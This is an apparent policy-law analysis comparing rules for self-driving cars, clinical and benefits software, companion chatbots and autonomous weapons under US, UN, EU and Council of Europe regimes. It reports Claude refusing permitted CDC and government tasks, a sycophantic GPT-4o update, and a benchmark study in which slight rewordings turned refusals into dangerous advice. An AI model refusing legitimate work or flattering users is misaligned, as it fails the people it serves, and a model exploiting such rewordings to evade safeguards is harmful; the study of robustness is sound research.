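On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026)). Under the United Nations treaty notice (2026), the regulation, listed as draft Regulation No. 185, will count as adopted unless countries object within six months. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to enter into force in January 2027.

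The regulation works through *type approval*, in which a national authority approves a model before sale and other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval. The manufacturer needs a safety case and audited safety management, and must monitor the cars and record safety data after launch. The rules do not set a single pass mark, such as a maximum crash rate. A separate UN regulation, No. 156, requires manufacturers to check whether each software update affects anything an authority has approved, and to go back to the authority if it does.

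The United States voted for the new framework but isn't a party to the treaty on type approval. It belongs to a parallel agreement, for which the UN forum drafted a global technical regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the draft's contents as similar, including simulation, track and road tests. The regulation would bind US manufacturers only if NHTSA turned it into a federal rule. NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance and taking comments until 31 July 2027.

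### When clinical software is a medical device

For clinical software, approval depends on what the software does and how the maker intends doctors to use it. US law exempts decision support from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a mammogram or a heart trace.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
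- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on it.

A program that warns about drug interactions can meet all four. Software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram fails the first, so the FDA regulates it as a device.

The FDA's 2022 guidance on these conditions expected exempt software to offer a doctor several options. Under the January 2026 revision, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules just because the software offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible for a drug with no good alternative. But the vendor decides whether only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees a single answer has less reason to think of others.

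Urgent alarms are still likely to count as devices, because a doctor who must act at once has no time to review the software's reasoning. The boundary has been less clear in practice. Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation, while Prenosis, a smaller company, obtained authorisation for its AI sepsis tool in 2024.

Most AI medical devices that need FDA authorisation go through a process called 510(k). The manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often by testing it on old patient records. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval, usually with clinical trials. The FDA rarely requires proof that doctors make better decisions with the software, so an authorised product could still make patients worse off.

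The exemption has a similar weakness. It assumes that a professional who can review the basis for a recommendation can also reject a bad one, which the Nigerian health workers struggled to do.

### Approving software changes in advance

Medical devices have the most developed rules for software changes. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that improves with new data, each retraining could mean months of waiting, so since 2022 US law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device.

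The plan describes the changes the company wants to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. Suppose a company sells software that finds bleeding on brain scans, and wants to retrain it whenever hospitals buy a new type of scanner. The plan might require at least 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity on a separate set of scans from the new machine, with no drop in either on scans from older machines. The company can release a version that passes to hospitals without another submission. If a version fails, or also looks for tumours, which the plan doesn't cover, the company can't release it without a new submission.

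This could work for other applications too, but the tests can become less reliable with reuse. If engineers try 50 versions against the same scans and release the best, some of its apparent improvement will be luck. The company needs to keep some scans that its engineers haven't used.

If a device turns out to be dangerous, the FDA can order a recall or withdraw its authorisation, though manufacturers start most recalls themselves. The hospital can also switch it off, which is often the quickest remedy, provided someone there is monitoring the software.

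### Benefits, hiring and sentencing

Decision support outside medicine has far fewer rules. No US agency approves fraud scores or hiring tools before use as the FDA approves medical devices, even though a wrong score can cause someone to lose a home or a job.

Under a White House memorandum of April 2025, federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, and stop using it if it doesn't meet the memorandum's requirements. These rules cover many decisions about federal benefits. But officials can grant waivers, and the memorandum doesn't apply to state agencies, such as the one in Arkansas that miscalculated people's hours of home care.

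Since 2023, New York City has required employers to have certain automated hiring tools independently audited for bias within the year before they use them. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. It doesn't check whether the tool picks good employees, so a tool that chose at random would do well. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and an employer can claim that its managers decide for themselves.

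The best-known US rule on risk scores in sentencing comes from *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. Judges must also receive written warnings, including that the company keeps its method secret and that some studies suggest the score may overstate the risk for minority defendants. These warnings are the main safeguard, although safety engineers treat warnings as a last resort.

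European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023 the EU's top court held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An agency therefore can't always avoid the rule by having an official sign off on each refusal.

### Chatbots: reminders and crisis protocols

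A general-purpose chatbot doesn't need approval before its release in the United States. A chatbot marketed as a treatment for depression is a medical device and generally needs FDA authorisation. If the company sells the same software for general conversation, it usually avoids that requirement, even though some users will treat the chatbot as a therapist.

The two main state laws apply to chatbots that offer companionship, and both rely heavily on reminders and crisis referrals.

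| | New York's AI companion law | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Telling users that it isn't human | At the start, though not more than once a day, and every three hours in a long conversation | When a reasonable person might think it was human |
| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol to detect warning signs and refer the user to crisis services | A protocol to prevent harmful content and refer the user to crisis services, published online |
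| Extra protection for known minors | None | A reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit content |
| Enforcement | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Injured users, who can seek a court order and at least $1,000 per violation |

It isn't entirely clear which products these laws cover. New York's law covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. California's covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not bots used only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT probably falls under California's definition, because many people use it for companionship. Whether it falls under New York's is more debatable, because it may not ask about emotions unless the user raises them.

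Neither the crisis protocols nor the reminders do much about delusions. A man who believes his chatbot has become conscious already knows that it isn't human, so a reminder every three hours may not change his mind. Neither law requires a company to test for sycophancy or to repeat its safety tests before an update. Both would have allowed OpenAI to release its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

From July 2027, California will also collect annual reports on how many crisis referrals each company makes. The number will be hard to interpret, because it would rise if more users were suicidal but also if the company got better at recognising them. Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned companies from offering therapy through AI. Licensed professionals there may still use AI for administrative tasks and, with the patient's consent, some supporting work.

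Federal action has been more limited. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children. The agency can use the answers in later cases, but the orders did not set safety requirements. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court and asked for a proposal to override others, though not those on child safety. California's protections for minors therefore seem less likely to be overridden than New York's reminders for adults, though an executive order can't repeal either law.

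### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires that the weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban them or require a person to approve each target. The appropriate level can differ between a warship's missile defence and a drone that searches for vehicles to attack.

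Senior US officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces use them. For the second approval, the military must show that it has tested the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also stay within the time and area limits that the commander sets and, if it can't, must stop or request further instructions. These approvals are in addition to the legal review that every US weapon needs.

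Some weapons don't need the senior review, including supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden attacks, and weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The military will most want a waiver during a war, when an enemy is also most likely to exploit a weapon's untested weaknesses.

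The Pentagon's directive is stricter about software changes than the chatbot laws are. After a change, testers must check that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or surroundings can also require a new senior review. But the Pentagon writes and applies the directive itself and can change it without asking Congress, and outsiders rarely see the results.

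### The Geneva talks

An international treaty could impose limits that a single defence ministry can't waive. Countries have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. Its members agreed in 1995 to ban blinding lasers, which were a new weapon at the time. But they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

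The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Supporters argued that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to the legal news site Jurist.

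The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections. It also cited an earlier paper in which it had said that humanitarian concerns must be balanced against the defence interests of states. Both countries are developing such weapons, so binding limits would restrict them more than they would restrict most of the seven proposers. That doesn't make their legal argument wrong, since the rules on distinction and proportionality do apply to every weapon. But those rules don't specify how long a drone may search for a target or whether it may target people at all.

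The conference ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. A group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and countries will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding deal this year. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

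Having a text to work on is some progress, but the consensus rule will still apply in 2028. Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as countries did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could finish sooner and agree on stronger rules, but the United States and Russia stayed out of both treaties and would probably stay out of this one.

### The four regimes compared

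The table covers the main US rules for each application, plus the UK and UN rules for vehicles and the Geneva talks on weapons.

| | Automated vehicle | Decision support | Chatbot | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must approve it before use? | No federal agency; the DMV in California; a national authority under the UK and UN schemes | The FDA if it is a medical device; usually nobody for benefits, hiring or sentencing | Nobody, unless the company markets it as a medical treatment | Senior Pentagon officials, with exemptions and waivers; no international body |
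| What evidence must the developer provide? | Self-certification federally; test miles and a safety case in California; a safety case under the UN regulation | Often equivalence to an existing device; a bias audit for some hiring tools in New York City | No test results before release; a crisis protocol in New York and California | Realistic testing and a legal review, mostly secret |
| Who can stop it? | NHTSA through a recall; the DMV by restricting or revoking a permit | The FDA for devices; the hospital or agency that uses it; sometimes a court | The company, or a court after a lawsuit | Commanders and the Pentagon; no treaty body |
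| What happens when the software changes? | No federal approval; a new California permit for some changes; a check against the existing approval under UN rules | A new FDA submission for significant changes, unless an approved plan covers them; few rules outside medicine | No required retest under the New York or California law | New safety tests, and a new senior review for some substantial changes |

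## Testing the EU AI Act against the four applications

The EU AI Act is written to apply across sectors, but its full list of safety duties applies to only one of the four applications, decision support. Robotaxis mostly come under vehicle law. Chatbots get disclosure rules and a few bans, and military weapons are outside the Act.

| | Main provisions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicle | Article 2(2); Annex I, Section B | High-risk in name, but vehicle law sets the duties |
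| Decision support | Article 6; Annex I, Section A; Annex III | High-risk in medicine, benefits, hiring and other listed fields, with some exemptions |
| Chatbot | Articles 5, 50, 53 and 55 | Disclosure, bans on some manipulation, and duties on the model's developer |
| Autonomous weapon | Article 2(3) | Excluded if the purpose is exclusively military |

Much depends on three definitions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system professionally. The *intended purpose* is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

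### Vehicles: high-risk in name

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. In draft guidance, the European Commission gives lane assistance as an example of a safety component, because the car could crash if the system steers unexpectedly, even though the manufacturer may sell it as a convenience. Software that does all the driving should qualify as a safety component even more easily.

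However, Annex I lists vehicles in Section B, and Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems in Section B products from nearly all of the Act. When the Commission writes new vehicle rules, it only has to take the Act's technical requirements into account. The European Union says in its 2026 amendments (the digital omnibus) that sector laws will incorporate matching requirements "in due course", but it sets no deadline for vehicles.

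The omnibus also moved machinery into Section B, with stricter conditions. By 2 August 2028, the rules for machinery must reflect the Act's technical requirements and its duties on quality management, monitoring and incident reporting. More of the AI Act's protections may therefore apply to a factory robot than to a robotaxi.

Leaving crashes to vehicle law seems reasonable, because the EU has had type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The main thing lost by doing so may be the Act's duty to check training data, which could reveal that a classifier fails to recognise people in yellow clothing. A robotaxi's voice assistant probably isn't a safety component, so it still has to tell passengers that it is an AI.

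### Decision support: two ways into the high-risk class

Medical software usually becomes high-risk through Section A of Annex I, which lists the EU's medical-device regulation. Under that regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment nearly always needs an assessment by an independent body. Epic's sepsis score would therefore be high-risk. A program that warns about drug interactions, which US law can exempt, would probably be high-risk too. The EU's top court held in 2017 that such a program can be a medical device.

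Other decision support is high-risk if its use appears in Annex III. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the fields covered. The list also includes software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, so it probably covers a fraud score like the Dutch one. For health insurance, though, Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing, so software that helps a private insurer refuse claims, as Cigna's does, seems to fall outside it.

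Some software in these fields is exempt because it has little influence on decisions. The European Commission's *Article 6* lists four cases:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished.
- It detects departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
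- It does a preparatory task for an assessment.

A program that sorts benefit claims by language could qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks claimants by their risk of fraud could not, because the exemption never applies to software that profiles people. The provider decides whether its product is exempt, though it must document its reasons and register the product. The exemption covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it doesn't apply to medical devices.

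A system isn't exempt just because a person makes the final decision. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. US law, by contrast, takes a professional's review into account. The EU's approach seems safer because some reviewers quickly approve what software recommends.

### Chatbots: disclosure, bans and duties on the model

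Article 50 requires a chatbot's provider to make sure users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*, notes that the rule took effect on schedule in August 2026, even though the omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. The rule, like New York's reminders, does little about delusions.

Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques, but only if these appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made. The result must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. OpenAI could argue that its sycophantic update of April 2025 did not use such techniques, because nobody set out to manipulate users.

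Another ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A harmful effect on behaviour is enough, even if it wasn't intended. A 15-year-old would qualify as vulnerable, and so probably would someone with a psychotic illness, but a lonely adult with no diagnosis might not. A regulator would also have to show that the chatbot exploited the vulnerability, which is harder than showing that it gave bad replies.

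The omnibus added bans, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks these bans, even without intending such material, if its system can foreseeably and reproducibly generate it and lacks reasonable safeguards. This test would also suit chatbots that repeatedly encourage suicidal users, but Article 5 doesn't apply it to those chatbots.

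The Act also regulates the general-purpose models behind most chatbots. Under Article 53, developers must document their models and give information to companies that build on them. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies that follow the code must decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors risk management, and who provides assurance.

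The model rules create a gap in incident reporting. An ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk, so its provider has no duty under Article 73 to report a user's suicide. OpenAI may still have to report a suicide linked to ChatGPT because it also makes the underlying model. A small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model has no such duty, and the model's developer may never hear about the death.

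The omnibus also changed who enforces the rules. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also makes the underlying model. A companion app built on another company's model usually remains under a national authority, even if it has the same faults.

### Weapons: excluded

Article 2(3) excludes AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers both drones that pick their own targets and decision support such as Lavender. The Act's recitals justify this partly on the grounds that international law is a more suitable framework for lethal force. International law still has no binding rules specifically for autonomous weapons.

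The Act's military exemption applies only to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same recognition software to an army and a police force, the Act covers the version sold to the police. If an army uses a general-purpose model that the developer also sells to the public, the Act's rules for general-purpose models still apply to it.

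### Duties that assume a stated purpose

The main duties on a high-risk system's provider show which kind of product the Act was designed for.

| Duty | What the provider must do | Role of the intended purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify, test for and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Tests need thresholds suited to the purpose |
| Data (Article 10) | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and check for bias | Data must represent the people on whom the system is meant to be used |
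| Logging (Article 12) | Make the system record events automatically | Records must be detailed enough for the purpose |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Oversight must address the intended use and foreseeable misuse |
| Incident reporting (Article 73) | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or 10 if someone dies | None |

The first four duties suit a sepsis score. Its developer can say which patients it is for, choose data from similar patients and set a maximum share of missed cases. For a chatbot that edits cover letters and discusses marriages, it is much harder to say what data would be representative or what error rate the chatbot should meet.

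The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to consider foreseeable misuse. This duty would be useful for a chatbot that people treat as a therapist, but it doesn't apply because an ordinary chatbot isn't classed as high-risk.

The oversight duty is also easier to meet formally than in practice. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but such awareness didn't fully protect the doctors in Pakistan with AI training from it.

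Harm triggers incident reporting, regardless of a system's stated purpose. A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to health, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory refusal of benefits could count. For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only for breaches of rights, while medical-device law covers deaths and injuries.

### What the omnibus changed

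The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the standards meant to explain them weren't ready. The omnibus, published on 24 July 2026, postponed the duties.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure by chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on generating non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material |
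| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as benefits and hiring (16 months late) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products, such as medical software (one year late) |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says the Act will take full effect in 2028. Even then, many older systems will be exempt. A high-risk system already on the market when its duties begin has to comply only once its design changes significantly. Putting one copy on the market before that date exempts the whole product line. A vendor could release a sepsis model in July 2028 and keep selling the same version to private hospitals for years without complying. This gives vendors a reason not to improve their software. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if they haven't changed.

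Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has mostly gained time. That is largely true for benefits and hiring software, where the duties are delayed but mostly intact, and less true for regulated products. Besides reclassifying machinery, the omnibus requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where it can limit the Act's duties because a sector law gives equal protection. This could reduce the Act's role in medicine. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices into Section B, alongside vehicles.

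### A nurse uses a general chatbot for triage

Suppose a nurse in an emergency department describes each patient to a general chatbot and asks whom to treat first. The developer offers the chatbot for everyday questions and writing, so it isn't high-risk when the hospital buys it. But Annex III lists emergency triage as a high-risk use.

If the hospital tells its nurses to use the chatbot this way, it changes the chatbot's intended purpose and, under *Article 25* of the AI Act, becomes the provider of a high-risk triage system. The developer is no longer the provider of that system, but it remains the provider of the general chatbot and the underlying model.

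The answer is less clear if one nurse does this against the hospital's rules, though the risk to patients is the same. A single employee's habit may not change a system's intended purpose, and if it does not, the triage system has no provider.

The hospital probably couldn't claim the exemption for preparatory tasks, because the ranking influences who gets treated first and assessing someone's health from personal data counts as profiling. A chatbot that only tidied up the nurse's notes might qualify. The Annex III entry covers only emergencies, so a clinic that used the chatbot to assign next week's appointments would have to check instead whether it had created a medical device.

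The developer could be the provider if it promoted the chatbot for triage. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft guidelines don't let a developer avoid the high-risk class just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. The exclusion has to match the developer's advertising, instructions and technical documents.

As the provider, the hospital can handle some duties well. It can keep records, train its nurses and find out what happened to each patient, which the developer can't. But it can't examine the model's training data. It would also need a long test. As with the school buses, showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 emergencies without a miss, or 150 days of records at 20 emergencies a day. The hospital would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model.

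In such cases, the omnibus requires the original provider to supply documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, and it adds fines for refusing. But this duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Another part of Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any AI in it. It isn't obvious how this fits with the opt-out, but an original provider that has ruled out triage can presumably refuse to sign.

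Many developers will probably choose the opt-out. A careful hospital would then have to buy a product made for triage from a vendor that has accepted responsibility for it. That is a reasonable result, as long as hospitals notice when nurses use the general chatbot anyway.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention binds governments and aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has no list of high-risk products but, like the EU AI Act, it treats the four applications differently.

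The convention fully covers public authorities and companies acting for them, so it applies to a government's benefits score. For other companies, each country can apply the convention's obligations or choose other measures. A robotaxi company or chatbot developer therefore faces only the rules its government chooses. Countries must also seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI, which is similar to the requirement in Article 50 of the AI Act.

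The convention leaves out all matters relating to national defence, which the Council of Europe's 1949 statute already puts outside the organisation's remit. The convention is slightly stricter about national security. Countries don't have to apply it to activities that protect their security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights. The AI Act excludes systems used only for defence or national security. A European army choosing a drone that selects its own targets therefore gets no guidance from either text and has to rely on the law of war and its own government's rules.

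## Choosing between common rules and separate rules

The EU set out to write one law for AI but left robotaxis to vehicle law and excluded military weapons. Other lawmakers have three main options: write separate rules for each field, pass one law for AI in general, or put common duties on the makers of general-purpose models and leave the rest to sector rules.

### Separate rules for each field

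In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026), Wang, Selbst and colleagues argue that regulators should generally target what AI is used for and what it does to people, not how it works. A sepsis score has one job, so evaluators know what to test and can repeat each other's results. The many uses of a general-purpose model often have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as the computing power used to train it. Those properties are a poor guide to who could get hurt. Wang and colleagues think rules aimed at the model itself tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

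Technical definitions also make rules easier to evade. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which may be just as risky. An AI developer could similarly train a model just below a computing threshold. Wang and colleagues would allow technical thresholds only if rules about uses are impractical, the risk is severe and comes from the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might meet all three conditions.

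This is a strong argument against regulating models by size, but a weaker one against regulating how they behave. The sycophantic GPT-4o update reached people who used ChatGPT for many purposes. A health regulator and a consumer regulator could each have looked for flattery in its own field, but only OpenAI could fix the fault. One good test before release might have caught it.

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, doubt that such tests prove much. Engineers understand physics well enough to infer that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at a lower speed, but nobody has a comparable theory of neural networks. The researchers took 160 dangerous requests from a safety benchmark, wrote each in 20 slightly different formats, and gave them to 11 language models. For most models, safety scores varied by at least 5% between formats, and for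 one by as much as 20%. Sometimes capitalizing a few letters turned a refusal into dangerous advice.

One proposal is for regulators to sort applications into two tiers without relying on benchmarks. High-risk applications, which may include diagnosis, self-driving cars and legal decisions, would need human oversight and audits of their real-world output. Lower-risk ones, such as summarisation tools, would need warnings and disclaimers.

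The experiment used fairly small models, and it mainly shows that testing a single wording isn't enough. A regulator could require many wordings and judge a model by its worst result. Waymo's crash record is also useful evidence as long as the cars keep driving in similar conditions, even though nobody fully understands the software.

The two tiers don't suit the four applications well. Requiring a person to supervise every self-driving car would end robotaxi services as they now operate, even though Waymo's cars seem to crash less than human drivers do. A companion chatbot could end up in the lower tier, where a disclaimer would do little to help someone with delusions. Since the tiers apply across fields, the proposal is also closer to a very short horizontal law than to separate rules.

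### One law for AI

The best argument for common rules is that separate rules leave gaps. In the United States, software that reads mammograms needs FDA authorisation, but software that produces welfare fraud scores needs no similar approval because welfare has no regulator that approves products. Common rules can protect people in fields without a strong regulator, including fields too new to have one.

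EU lawmakers are the best-known supporters of this approach. In the United States, Colorado passed a law in 2024 that set requirements for "high-risk" AI across many fields.

Wang and colleagues accept part of the argument for common rules. Software for hiring, lending and screening tenants does much the same job in each field, so it raises similar concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability. A common right to an explanation makes sense for all three, but it would do little to help a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi. The case for a horizontal law is therefore strongest for decision support, where the EU AI Act also applies most fully.

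### A common layer with sector rules on top

Supporters of the third option want duties on both the company that makes a general-purpose model and the companies that adapt it. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory to show why regulating only the companies that adapt the model can backfire.

In the simplest version of their game, a maker brings its AI to safety level b₀. An adapter, such as a medical software company, then raises the finished product to level b₁. They share the revenue, which rises with b₁, and each pays for its own safety work:

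maker's profit = δ × r × b₁ − c₀ × b₀²

adapter's profit = (1 − δ) × r × b₁ − c₁ × (b₁ − b₀)²

Here r is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the maker's share, and c₀ and c₁ determine the costs. Because costs rise with the square of the improvement, each further improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose r is 4, the companies split revenue equally, and c₀ and c₁ are both 1. Without regulation, each company does one unit of safety work, because beyond that point the extra cost would exceed its extra revenue. The finished product has a safety level of 2.

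A regulator now requires the finished product to have a safety level of at least 1.6 but requires nothing from the maker. The maker can stop its safety work, because the adapter must make up the difference and still earns a small profit. The maker loses 0.8 in revenue but saves 1 in costs. The rule has lowered the product's safety from 2 to 1.6.

| Minimum safety level | Maker's level (b₀) | Final safety (b₁) | Maker's profit | Adapter's profit |
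|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.6 for the finished product only | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 2.2 for the finished product only | 0.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 1.1 for the maker, 2.2 for the finished product | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

A strict rule that applies only to the finished product makes it safer but leaves the adapter with no profit. Safety minimums for both companies achieve the same safety and leave both better off than without regulation, because each can count on the other to meet its minimum.

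The result depends on the assumption that safer products earn more. That may be true of a triage tool, but the GPT-4o update shows that users can like a chatbot more when it is less safe. A weak rule for the adapter can't reduce the maker's safety work if the maker would have done none anyway. The game also represents safety as a single quantity that a regulator can measure, and it uses no data from real companies.

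The warning is still useful, because makers can already shift safety work to others. Under the EU AI Act, a developer that clearly rules out high-risk uses of its chatbot doesn't have to help a hospital that turns it into a triage tool. Laufer and colleagues give regulators a reason to set minimum safety requirements for the developer too, at least for faults that only the developer can fix.

### One model, several fields: Anthropic and the Pentagon

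Separate rules work best when each product belongs to one field, but the same general-purpose model can be a companion for one person, a clinical adviser for another and a planning aid for an army. The US government's experience with Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, is an example of the trouble this causes.

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Precautions that made sense for the general public hindered disease experts. Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix this. Anthropic had already made a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security work.

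The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov in March 2025 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

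On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

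Anthropic said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance. It said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that a company shouldn't have a veto over lawful military operations. An official said Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time to request exceptions, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The official also warned that the company might disable or alter Claude mid-mission. Thayer (2026) supports the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the military faces operational uncertainty if the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful uses.

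The government used two laws against Anthropic, and the courts have disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation made under the first law. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising its views, and that the company could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had such access.

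On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). The majority relied on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

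The majority's concern about built-in restrictions is reasonable, since a model can refuse a task even if nobody at the company interferes. Its concern about unpredictability seems to apply equally to the other companies' models that the Pentagon has replaced Claude with. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

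Replacing Claude took longer than planned because many systems relied on it, according to the Korean news site iNews24, citing the BBC. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Pentagon's early use of advanced models tuned for the military. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the technology chief of Palantir, a defence software company, said the change had no operational impact.

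On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

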